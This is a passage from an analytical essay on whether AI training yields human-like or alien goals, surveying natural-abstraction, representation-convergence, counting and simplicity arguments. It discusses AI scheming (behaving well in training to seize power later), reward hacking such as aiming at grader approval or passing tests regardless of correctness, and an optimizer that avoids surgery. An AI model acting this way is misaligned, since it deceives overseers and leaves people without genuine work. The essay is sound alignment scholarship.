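Training may favour some goals over others partly because a network already has certain concepts when developers start to reward its behaviour. By then, a language model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing. Some researchers conclude that it will acquire human goals easily and alien ones only with difficulty, which would undermine premise 2 of the argument for alien values.

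### Trees and human values

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made an early version of this case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He considers a computer model of a forest that tracks every molecule. The model contains all the information about the trees, but someone who wanted to count them would first have to work out which collections of molecules were trees. Neural networks that learn to predict data seem to learn such groupings on their own. Researchers have found single neurons, or simple combinations of a few, that become active when a picture contains a tree.

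Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A tree's height might make a detectable difference to someone across the valley, but the exact positions of its molecules don't. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it keeps the summary and drops the rest, so networks with different designs and data should learn similar summaries.

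Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction and that values are part of what it summarizes, much as a branching pattern is part of what "tree" summarizes. Human values may seem too arbitrary for this, since they are a jumble of impulses that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He argues that trees are also messy products of evolution, and networks still learn the concept of a tree. He guessed a 70 per cent chance that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later gave a probability of at least 85 per cent that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less certain about human values themselves. An AI could have clear concepts of friendship and freedom without a concept of how people weigh them against each other.

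### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth's account predicts that dissimilar networks will represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured this similarity by comparing which items each network represents as close together. For each item in a collection, they found its nearest neighbours in two networks and counted how many the networks had in common. The score ranges from 0, when the networks share no neighbours, to 1, when they share all of them.

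Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike in how they represented images. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions agreed with a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. The agreement reached only 0.16, however, and they leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

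They also describe an idealized world in which agreement would be complete. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, such a network will represent the similarity of *a* and *b*, up to a constant, as

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If red and orange occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4, whether the network learned from photographs or sentences. This requires every photograph and every sentence to carry full information about the event behind it. Huh and colleagues admit that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Many human values are more like that sentence than like the colour red, so agreement between pictures and captions is weak evidence about them.

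Later tests weakened the evidence further. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much larger collection. Vision and language models shared about 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, but 0.8 per cent in a collection of 15 million pairs. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, so they conclude that the models share broad categories and differ in the details. They also found that the gains in agreement from better language models had levelled off.

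Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noticed that larger networks can score higher by chance, partly because researchers often search all pairs of layers and report the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much agreement remained. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared, but agreement about close neighbours survived. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict because they apply standards of different strength. They attribute at least part of the drop in the large collection to ten neighbours covering a shorter distance there. They also show that the correction for chance can itself remove a trend, so the question of overall convergence remains open.

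Similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a different measure. Much of the similarity must therefore come from shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that such scores can't show what a representation is about. If people in the training data call a decision fair exactly when it is fair, an internal signal that accompanies those decisions could stand for fairness or for what people call fair.

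It is still plausible that language models have good concepts of human values, because they read about those values directly and discuss them sensibly. The comparisons between networks add little support for this. They also give a reason for caution, since two minds can share the category "a good life" and disagree about details that would matter greatly under extreme optimization.

### How a concept could become a motive

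In Wentworth's account, developers first train a network to predict, and it forms a simple representation of human values. They then train it on feedback about what people want. The network could build a new model of whatever produces the feedback, but it can already score well by using the representation it has. Gradient descent would need only a small change to connect that representation to the network's behaviour. The network would therefore end up with better values than the imperfect feedback expresses.

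This can fail if the feedback is systematically wrong. Suppose doctors grade 1,000 answers to medical questions and make 50 mistakes. If the mistakes are random, a model that aims at good answers will match about 950 of the grades, and a model that aims at the doctors' approval can't be expected to do better on new answers. But if the doctors made all 50 mistakes because a wrong answer sounded confident, the model that aims at approval can match all 1,000 grades, and enough training will favor it. Wentworth says that the feedback must be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how the graders go wrong, and that such feedback may not exist.

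He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance, assuming that the network already had a simple representation of human values. He gave that assumption a 70 per cent chance, so the two together come to between 7 and 14 per cent. He put the whole route at about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. So although his essay popularized alignment by default, he expected it to fail about nine times in ten. The failure he thought most likely was an AI that only looks as if it is doing what people want, because developers keep the versions that look good. Such an AI would be dangerous, but a desire for approval has an obvious link to training and would not be alien.

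### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

In 2023 another alignment researcher, Quintin Pope, replied to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the risk at around 5 per cent.

Pope objected to picturing humans as a tiny part of a huge space of possible minds. Real data with many dimensions usually lie along thin, tangled strands with empty space between them, and he expected the minds that people can build to be distributed in a similar way, because few learning methods work well enough and the available data are mostly human text. In one technique he mentioned, varying about 40 numbers is enough to train a network with roughly 30 million weights, although he noted that ordinary training is much less restricted. His argument is a good reason not to infer the probability of inhuman goals from the size of the space of possible minds.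 It doesn't show that the resulting goals are alike, because even 40 yes-or-no choices allow about a trillion combinations.

Yudkowsky compares AI training to evolution, pointing out that natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people today use contraception and eat ice cream. Pope replies that selection acted on genes, which only set up the brain's learning process, so each generation had to learn its values again, whereas gradient descent changes the trained network directly. Pope also argues that selection could not have given early humans a motive to pursue genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model does have a concept of human welfare, so training can attach a motive to it.

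He explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. People come to like it because eating it activates the brain's reward system, so he concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad behaviour. Pope admits that this is hard, since developers often use learned reward models without knowing exactly what those models reward. But he thinks developers can most easily teach behaviour they have many examples of. Human text contains countless people acting decently but nobody whose only goal is to make a perfect copy of a strawberry, the task Yudkowsky uses to illustrate how hard it is to give an AI even a simple goal.

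One critic of Pope's views answered that people owe much of their kindness to inborn drives, which nobody yet knows how to specify. Adults' ratings capture their preferences, which result from those drives and much else. A child who hears about kindness is already disposed to care about other people, but a network that reads about it may not be. The comparison with evolution is therefore weaker than Yudkowsky suggests, but rejecting it doesn't settle whether learning a human concept without the drive behind it is enough to give an AI human goals.

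### Genies that understand wishes

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asks what the older arguments led people to expect. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to get further away from the centre of a burning building, and finds that the wish leaves out almost everything he wants for her. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI.

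GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people meant and generally gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and Soares had expected difficulty with something between an AI understanding human values and caring about them, namely obtaining a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. Developers can now get something close to this by asking a language model. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that Yudkowsky and Soares had expected AIs never to understand them. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, said that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such language ability so early.

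Barnett is right that a developer who can refer to a model's existing concept of human welfare no longer needs to write down a definition of it. This weakens Bostrom's point that simple goals are easier to build. But an ordinary person's judgement may fail on plans that no such person could understand. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, and says the early essays didn't demand it.

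Yudkowsky also sets a modest standard in his 2022 essay on "AGI ruin". In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says he isn't asking for an AI with exactly human values. He thinks current techniques are not on course to achieve even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1", and that the main obstacle is getting an AI to care.

### Knowing and caring

An AI that understands people poorly will make bad predictions about them, and training will correct its understanding. Yudkowsky and his allies argue that nothing corrects an AI's final goals in this general way, because an AI can predict the economy or the stars equally well whether or not it cares about anyone. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could make diamonds for its programmers as a means to that end, and training would reward it as much as an AI that wanted diamonds for their own sake.

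One defender of this view added that abilities support each other but values don't. Skill at one video game tends to help with others, whereas an AI that has acquired half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. Critics replied that training can supply that pressure. An AI that has learned never to lie will lose reward if it tells murderers where their victim is hiding, so it will learn that exception next. As its behaviour improves, the remaining corrections become more detailed.

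The critics are right about any mistake that appears in training, but the AI that wants pi makes no such mistakes, so correction would not change it. Such an AI is possible, but that doesn't make it likely, and we would need an explanation of why training produced a desire for pi rather than a desire for diamonds. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief forum posts, Barnett applies this reasoning to GPT-4. He accepts that it might understand morality without caring about it, or lie about its motives, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalizes as a person's would. Whether it does depends on how closely the model resembles a person.

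### The predictor and the person

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that language models will resemble the people whose text they learn from. They imagine an excellent actress who studies the drunks in a bar until she can predict what each of them will say. She learns to act drunk without getting drunk. Being drunk might make her confuse one person with another, so anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would undo the drunkenness. Similarly, a language model would get worse at predicting stories about drug trips if its own processing became disordered.

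People often predict someone's anger by imagining being angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because human brains are alike. They argue that a network can't take this shortcut, because it starts out unlike any human and must learn to predict many different people. They also doubt that predicting a complex event usually involves simulating it in detail, because predicting well means keeping track of many possibilities at once. They think an AI trained only on the kindest things people have written might move them to tears, but "it wouldn't be real".

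Their argument is a good reason not to infer human feelings from human-sounding text. But drunkenness is a convenient example because it impairs almost all thinking, whereas a lasting concern for other people need not make anyone worse at prediction. The actress also had motives before she walked into the bar, while a network begins with random weights. Pope thinks that predicting text is something these models do, not something they want, so a model may have no wishes of its own behind the characters it plays.

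Post-training also changes the task from predicting many different people to behaving like one helpful character in every conversation. Experiments on personas are needed to test whether the model then takes on that character's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone who expects the inner machinery to match the outward character needs a further argument. Expecting alien motives requires a further argument too, because the difference between predicting people and being a person doesn't show what other goals the model would have.

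### How much does knowing a concept help?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data make an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they write in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* that "this doesn't help much". They compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, than the collected works of Shakespeare, but won't produce either.

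How much an improvement helps depends on the starting point. If the chance of a humane goal is one in 10³⁰ without human text, making it a trillion times more likely still leaves it negligible. If the chance is one in 1,000, making it a hundred times more likely raises it to one in ten. The monkeys illustrate the first case but give no reason to think that AI resembles it. Wentworth's figures, which are guesses like those above, don't settle the matter either. He estimates the chance of success only for a network that has a simple concept of human values, so nobody can calculate how much the concept helps.

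The monkeys also get no correction, unlike a network in training. *Hamlet* opens with "Who's there?", which takes 12 keystrokes. A monkey typing at random on a 30-key typewriter would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average to get them all right. If someone kept each correct character and let the monkey try again for the next, it would need only about 360 keystrokes on average. Gradient descent makes gradual corrections of this kind. But a monkey that finished the line would have no interest in *Hamlet*, and Yudkowsky and Soares could argue that an AI whose behaviour had been corrected until it looked kind would likewise not care about kindness. The comparison then depends on their argument about caring and adds little to it.

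They are also pessimistic because they think an AI must care in exactly the right way. They expect its drives to be a tangle in which human concepts might play some part, and they doubt that a jumble of such concepts would add up to good values. This is a version of premise 3, and human data only partly answer it, because an AI could have a good concept of freedom and still give freedom too little weight.

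Researchers could measure part of the effect of human text on a model's goals by training two models on texts that differ only in how much they discuss honesty, for example, then giving both the same feedback and comparing them in unfamiliar situations. A large difference would show that knowing a concept helps training to instil the matching behaviour. It would also be evidence about motives, although a model that wanted only approval might pass the same tests.

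### When reinforcement learning makes up more of training

Pope assumes that AIs learn mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning afterwards. The critic who raised inborn drives says Pope's argument would not apply to an AI trained very differently. In his view, a pre-trained model outputs the text it predicts, whereas a brain, or an AI built like one, acts on desires that are separate from its predictions. He finds both optimistic and pessimistic arguments plausible for systems like today's language models, but expects the most powerful AIs to be of a different kind.

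Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-2 learned only to predict text, while newer models also learn by solving computer-generated maths problems and by giving answers that another AI rates highly. A model that solves a problem gets the same reward whether it uses a textbook method or one nobody has written down.

Some evidence suggests that further training can weaken what a network learned from people. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained on captions agreed unusually well with language models, but agreed less after additional training to sort images into categories. The additional training was not reinforcement learning, and the comparison covered only concepts, not goals. Huh and colleagues expect systems that must do many tasks to converge, but warn that a specialized system may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Shi and colleagues found that in small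 models the training objective affects which similarities recur from run to run, but several of their predictions failed for ordinary trained networks.

*Convergence Without Understanding* may matter more here. The language models in that study represented their inputs in similar ways but disagreed in their reasoning, and the researchers compare them to mammals whose early visual systems are alike but whose planning and decision-making differ. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards plans and decisions, so it acts on the part of a model that shared concepts seem to constrain least. None of these studies measured goals, however, and they can't show how an AI's motives change as reinforcement learning makes up more of its training.

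More reinforcement learning also gives a model more chances to find regular mistakes in its rewards. A model in the example of the doctors might start by aiming at good answers and learn only after many rounds that confident ones get more reward. Its answers would then improve and later get worse, as happened in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Christiano's point about kindness applies too, since training will remove a humane motive only if it loses reward. Helping a user honestly may not lose reward in most tasks, but it will whenever cheating would go unnoticed.

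A goal learned through reinforcement learning may still be easy to recognize. Developers who reward a programming model for passing automatic tests may get one that aims to pass tests whether or not the program works. Passing tests is a human concept, and an engineer could have predicted the problem. More reinforcement learning therefore gives reason to doubt that a model's goals will be humane before it gives reason to doubt that people will recognize them. Recognition becomes less certain if training continues until a model relies on concepts that no human text contains. A system that had designed computer chips through millions of rounds of trial and error might respond to patterns that no engineer had named, and human writing would then be a poor guide to its goals.

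## Counting and simplicity arguments, 2023 to 2026

Human writing may make humane goals easier to learn, but that doesn't show how likely an AI is to acquire them. Many people who expect inhuman goals rely on a counting argument like the one Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019, that most goals that fit the training are wrong ones. From 2023 onwards, researchers disputed whether the greater number of wrong goals makes an AI more likely to acquire one.

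### Two ways of counting schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers whether an advanced AI would behave well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for collecting gold coins. If it collects them without scheming, it must want something very close to what earns the reward, such as gold coins, golden round things or the reward itself. If it is scheming, it could have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many staples as possible, and would collect coins only to keep the developers from changing that goal before it can act on it.

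The strict counting argument is that the goals that lead to scheming outnumber the other goals that earn high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer unless something else prevents it. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this argument, because training may favour one whole class of AIs over another. A town might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he eats. Carlsmith imagines that scheming goals outnumber the others by 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, or about 10<sup>30</sup> to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the range of possible goals, a hundred steps that work against schemers would cancel that ratio. A large training run may have more than a million steps.

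Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. On this argument, an AI could become a schemer in many ways and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong reason to think training will avoid it. The number of goals still matters, and he wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that an AI behaves well to get its developers a pay rise, because that requires one peculiar goal. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, but says it is the one that moves him. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained with standard 2023 methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

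Scheming and alien goals are different. An AI could scheme in order to maximize human happiness, and one that never schemed could still want something bizarre that happened to match its training. But the number of goals that fit the training depends greatly on whether scheming would help an AI achieve its goals. If it would, the goals that fit include ones involving staples, hydrogen or the digits of pi. If it wouldn't, most of the goals that fit will be close to the intended ones but not the same, with a traceable link to the training.

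Carlsmith doubts that scheming would always be a good strategy. Training might keep changing the AI's goals even while it cooperated, and it might never gain the power it was waiting for. Anyone who uses his counting argument to argue for alien goals must therefore also show that scheming is a good strategy for AIs with many different goals.

### Simple goals

Carlsmith also examines an argument that schemers can have simpler goals. Training might favour a goal that takes few of the network's weights to store, because the network can use the remaining weights to earn more reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training could give it a very simple one. An AI that values honesty and helpfulness for their own sake needs a more complicated goal.

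He thinks schemers probably do have this advantage but that it is tiny. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million weights on average, a millionth of the total. This overstates what a schemer would save, because it also needs to understand honesty in order to fake it. It could save weights only in the part of the network that directs its efforts towards a particular concept. If the network has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about 10<sup>15</sup>, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 weights out of a trillion.

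A schemer also has to do extra thinking. It must work out that behaving well will serve its goals, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith supposes that the first task takes ten steps in a network that can perform 10,000 steps in a row. That is 0.1 per cent of its thinking time, a thousand times the share of its weights that it could save by not encoding honesty at all. He calls this a toy calculation, but guesses that the extra thinking is a bigger disadvantage than the complexity of an honest goal.

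Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favoured simple goals, and maximizing hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, an AI trained only to collect gold coins might come to want hydrogen, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. That goal would be fully alien, but he is sceptical that this would happen. The concepts that matter most in training may also be the simplest to turn into goals. If so, simplicity would also favour the intended goal and the goal of getting reward.

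### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Generalizing requires computing a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. The strict counting argument would therefore imply that training nearly always produces networks that overfit.

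They illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 pairs, and a function that gets those right could assign any of the sums to each of the other 99,999,008. About 2.75 × 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions therefore fit the training data perfectly. A function picked at random from these would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right, and the share that get more than half right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. Yet the real network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

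Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks got nearly perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new examples. Some had weights close to those of a normally trained network that was right on 98.5 per cent of new examples, so normal training avoids the bad networks even though they are nearby.

This is a decisive objection to any argument that gives every function the same probability. Carlsmith, who had already rejected the strict argument, replied that the objection shows less about scheming. In his example, Bob's city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and Bob goes golfing. Someone counting venues would have wrongly predicted the cinema, but we learn little from Bob's choice of golf about where he will have dinner. To conclude that schemers are unlikely,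 one would need to find a property that training favours and that networks which generalize have but schemers lack. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously like a network that adds correctly in training and answers at random later.

Another commenter on the essay extended the parallel from arithmetic to goals, pointing out that the CoinRun AI learned to go for the coin when researchers moved it to random places in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, although countless strange rules would also have matched those levels. A defender of counting answered that the CoinRun AI was far too limited to scheme. He argued that if a system can scheme, almost every goal fits its training, including goals that extra examples would otherwise rule out.

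### Equal probabilities for what?

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. They point out that the rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails when applied to every angle at which a die might come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. The rule would also give every event a probability of one half if the possibilities were simply that it happens or that it doesn't.

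They also mention the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. In one version, the factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and nobody knows anything else about their sizes. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube has sides shorter than 1 centimetre is one half. But a cube that small has a volume below 1 cubic centimetre, out of a maximum of 8, so if all volumes are equally likely, the chance is one eighth. Both calculations start from the same complete ignorance about the cubes' sizes, but they give different probabilities.

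Carlsmith asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems reasonable to give each a probability of about one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to make the odds equal, as people do with dice. Belrose and Pope don't explain why indifference seems right in this case but wrong for an AI's goals.

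Goals have no natural unit to count, unlike the town, where we can count people because a person committed the murder. Someone could count the desire for paperclips as one goal, or as a million goals, one for each exact length of wire. They could divide the desire for human flourishing just as finely, by how much weight it gives to friendship, knowledge and so on. The ratio of alien to human goals depends on these choices, and counting can't determine which is right. The choice matters less if human goals remain a tiny share under every sensible way of counting, as one participant in a later discussion argued, but he also had to decide which ways were sensible.

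### Whether there are goals to count

The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental facts, those that explain the others. An AI's goals might count as fundamental if the AI stored a goal in one place and had a separate mechanism for pursuing whatever was stored there. Training would then have to fill that place with one of many possible goals, and the AI's behaviour would follow from it. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns habits triggered by different situations, and that people describe some of the resulting patterns as goals.

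They argue that a network with a general engine for pursuing any goal would be wasteful, since it would have to store information useless for its actual task. They also doubt that an explicit objective inside an AI would determine what the whole system does. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to write many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the system to pick something like endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because a network trained on ordinary medical records would not rate that as especially safe.

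The example is a good reason to doubt that searching harder for plans must lead to scheming, but it is less reassuring about the strange results such a search can produce. Endless cleaning helps neither the patients nor the hospital, and it comes from the kind of extreme optimization that Gao and colleagues studied.

Belrose and Pope compare the pessimists to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Fodor thought natural selection couldn't determine the answer, and he took this as an objection to the theory. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

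Carlsmith thinks this view leaves out how the idea of a goal can help explain behaviour. When he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, his idea of being there helps explain the purchase. If AIs plan in this way, the same will be true of them. In later comments, Belrose said that the essay hadn't meant to deny that some AIs are well described as having goals, and that its argument against goal realism was a backup in case someone found a way to defend the principle of indifference.

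Premise 1 can be stated in terms of behaviour even if AIs have no inner goals. An observer could describe how the maze robots differed on a new grid without mentioning wants. Belrose and Pope themselves consider it an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Their view makes it harder to picture a hidden self that wants staples, but it doesn't predict how a system will act when its situation changes.

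### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on objectives inside networks, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, or settings of a network's weights, instead of functions. A simple function has far more programs of a given length than a complicated one, because its shortest program leaves more room for comments or other text that does nothing.

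Among programs exactly 100 bits long, a function that needs only 10 bits has 2<sup>90</sup> programs, because the other 90 bits can take any values. A function that needs 60 bits has only 2<sup>40</sup>, so a random choice among the programs is 2<sup>50</sup> times more likely to produce the simpler function. Addition has a short program. A random table of answers to 100 million addition problems takes up about 179 megabytes, and most such tables have no program much shorter than that. So if Hubinger counts programs, he correctly predicts that networks can learn to add.

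A commenter concluded that counting and simplicity were two forms of the same argument. A list of possible goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list that contains only "helpfulness". Similarly, a program that stops after "the goal is" is shorter than one that goes on to name helpfulness. When the shorter program runs, the computer might take whatever is next in its memory as the goal. An instruction to pick a goal at random can therefore be simple even when the resulting goal is complicated.

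A critic of the counting argument asked what counting adds once simplicity determines how much weight each possible goal gets. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. Almost all possible values for the coin's bias are wrong, but the true value is very likely close to 0.6, because the tosses make some values much more probable than others. Defenders answered that every reasonable weighting they could think of still gives most of the weight to goals that people would not want.

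Belrose and Pope had also challenged the pessimists' simplicity argument by drawing a parallel with overfitting. They wrote that giving the same answer to every new problem is simpler than solving each one, so a preference for simplicity should also lead networks to overfit. This parallel is weaker than their first. As Carlsmith pointed out, a network that fits the training problems and then switches to a constant answer isn't simple, because its program has to contain both the training answers and a rule for when to switch.

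Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had written two papers based on counting arguments, criticized the pessimists separately after reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He accepted that counting settings of the weights was better than counting functions, but said nobody had done it. The pessimists would need to know how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, given the network's design and the many different weights that can compute the same function. Hubinger agreed that researchers don't understand that space well enough to count effectively. Turner concluded that the existing arguments provide almost no evidence that larger models trained with pre-training and light post-training will become schemers.

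He didn't claim that AI was safe, and he worried that people would turn models into agents and give them large-scale projects. His argument excluded systems deliberately trained to act autonomously, so his conclusion doesn't cover models that developers train with reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a habit of planning ahead may earn the reward.

### Evidence for simplicity bias

Hubinger's answer requires neural networks to favour simple functions in roughly the way that random programs do. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this with a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 combinations of inputs and therefore 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible functions. They set the weights at random many times,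 without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. All the functions that came up often were simple by a measure based on file compression, which counts a function as simple if its list of 128 answers has many repeated patterns. A function that always answers no is simple by this measure, while one whose answers are chosen by coin toss usually isn't.

That experiment left open whether training has the same bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describe a 2021 study by some of the same researchers that compared gradient descent with random sampling. It measured how often each method arrived at a given function among those that fit the training data. The frequencies were roughly the same across many networks and data sets, so gradient descent seems to get much of its simplicity bias from the way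 weights correspond to functions.

In their own experiment, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. They again used seven inputs, trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than guessing on the test. A network with the usual bias did well when the correct function was simple. When they weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, the network did much worse. It was still heavily biased, since the simplest functions remained about 10<sup>25</sup> times more likely than the average one.

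Their explanation is that the number of functions with a description of *K* bits grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>, while the usual network computes each of them with a probability of roughly 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The two effects cancel, so before training the network is about as likely to compute a complicated function as a simple one. The training data can then determine which kind it learns. With a weaker bias toward simple functions, the network would mostly compute complicated ones because there are so many of them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, concludes that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions.

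This finding gives Hubinger's reply experimental support. It also shows why the number of alternatives matters, because even a strong bias is outweighed if that number grows faster than the probability of each alternative falls.

Belrose wrote in the 2024 discussion that it would be a shock if the simplicity that networks favour had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues count against this, at least for small networks. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, so they used file compression as a substitute. They found similar patterns in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, though they couldn't carry out the full calculation for those networks. They also think that models such as GPT-4 owe much of their success to biases other than simplicity.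 All these experiments measured how networks classify inputs, and a goal that guides long plans may differ greatly in complexity from a rule for sorting pictures.

### Weighing goals in bits

A simplicity bias might, for example, give each goal that fits the training a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is the goal's length in bits in the network's own code. Each extra bit would then halve a goal's weight.

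Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, and 1,000 alien goals of 40 bits each fit the training equally well. The intended goal has a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, and the alien goals have a combined weight of 1,000 × 2<sup>−40</sup>. The intended goal therefore has 2<sup>20</sup>/1,000, or about 1,049, times the weight of all the alien goals combined. If the intended goal takes 200 bits instead, the alien goals together have 1,000 × 2<sup>160</sup>, or about 2<sup>170</sup>, times its weight.

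| Length of the intended goal | Against 1,000 alien goals of 40 bits | Against a trillion alien goals of 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,049 to 1 in favour | About 950,000 to 1 against |
| 30 bits | About even | About 980 million to 1 against |
| 200 bits | About 2<sup>170</sup> to 1 against | About 2<sup>200</sup> to 1 against |

The length of the intended goal's description depends on how compactly the network encodes human concepts. If pre-training has given the network a million concepts, a 20-bit label can pick out any one of them. The intended goal then takes 20 bits if one of those concepts matches what the developers want, or 200 if the network has to combine ten. Wentworth hopes that human values have a simple representation inside the network, which in these terms means a short label.

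Even if the intended goal has a short label, training may not produce it if too many other goals also fit. A million concepts can form a trillion ordered pairs, each 40 bits long. If every pair were a goal that fitted the training, the pairs together would be far more likely than an intended goal of 20 bits. Single concepts such as hydrogen would each be as likely as the intended goal. Ordinary training rules out almost all of these alternatives, because an AI that openly pursued hydrogen would collect few gold coins. But a scheming AI could collect the coins during training in order to pursue hydrogen later. The case for alien goals is therefore much stronger if scheming is easy than if AIs have to want something close to the reward in order to earn it.

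The most serious competitor to the intended goal may be the desire for approval, which isn't alien. "Make the graders approve" could have as short a description as the intended goal.

All of this assumes that training makes a goal's probability proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, which nobody has shown. In Carlsmith's calculation, a simpler goal has an advantage only because it frees weights for other uses, and a 50-bit difference hardly matters in a network with a trillion weights. Under the 2<sup>−*L*</sup> rule, the same 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Researchers also can't read a goal's length from a network's code, because the length depends on the language used to describe the goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for programs that describe human preferences. And if someone assigns short descriptions to goals because those goals are likely, then "simple"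 only means "likely" and can't explain why training would produce them, as both Carlsmith and Belrose and Pope warn.

### When ignorance is a reason to expect the worst

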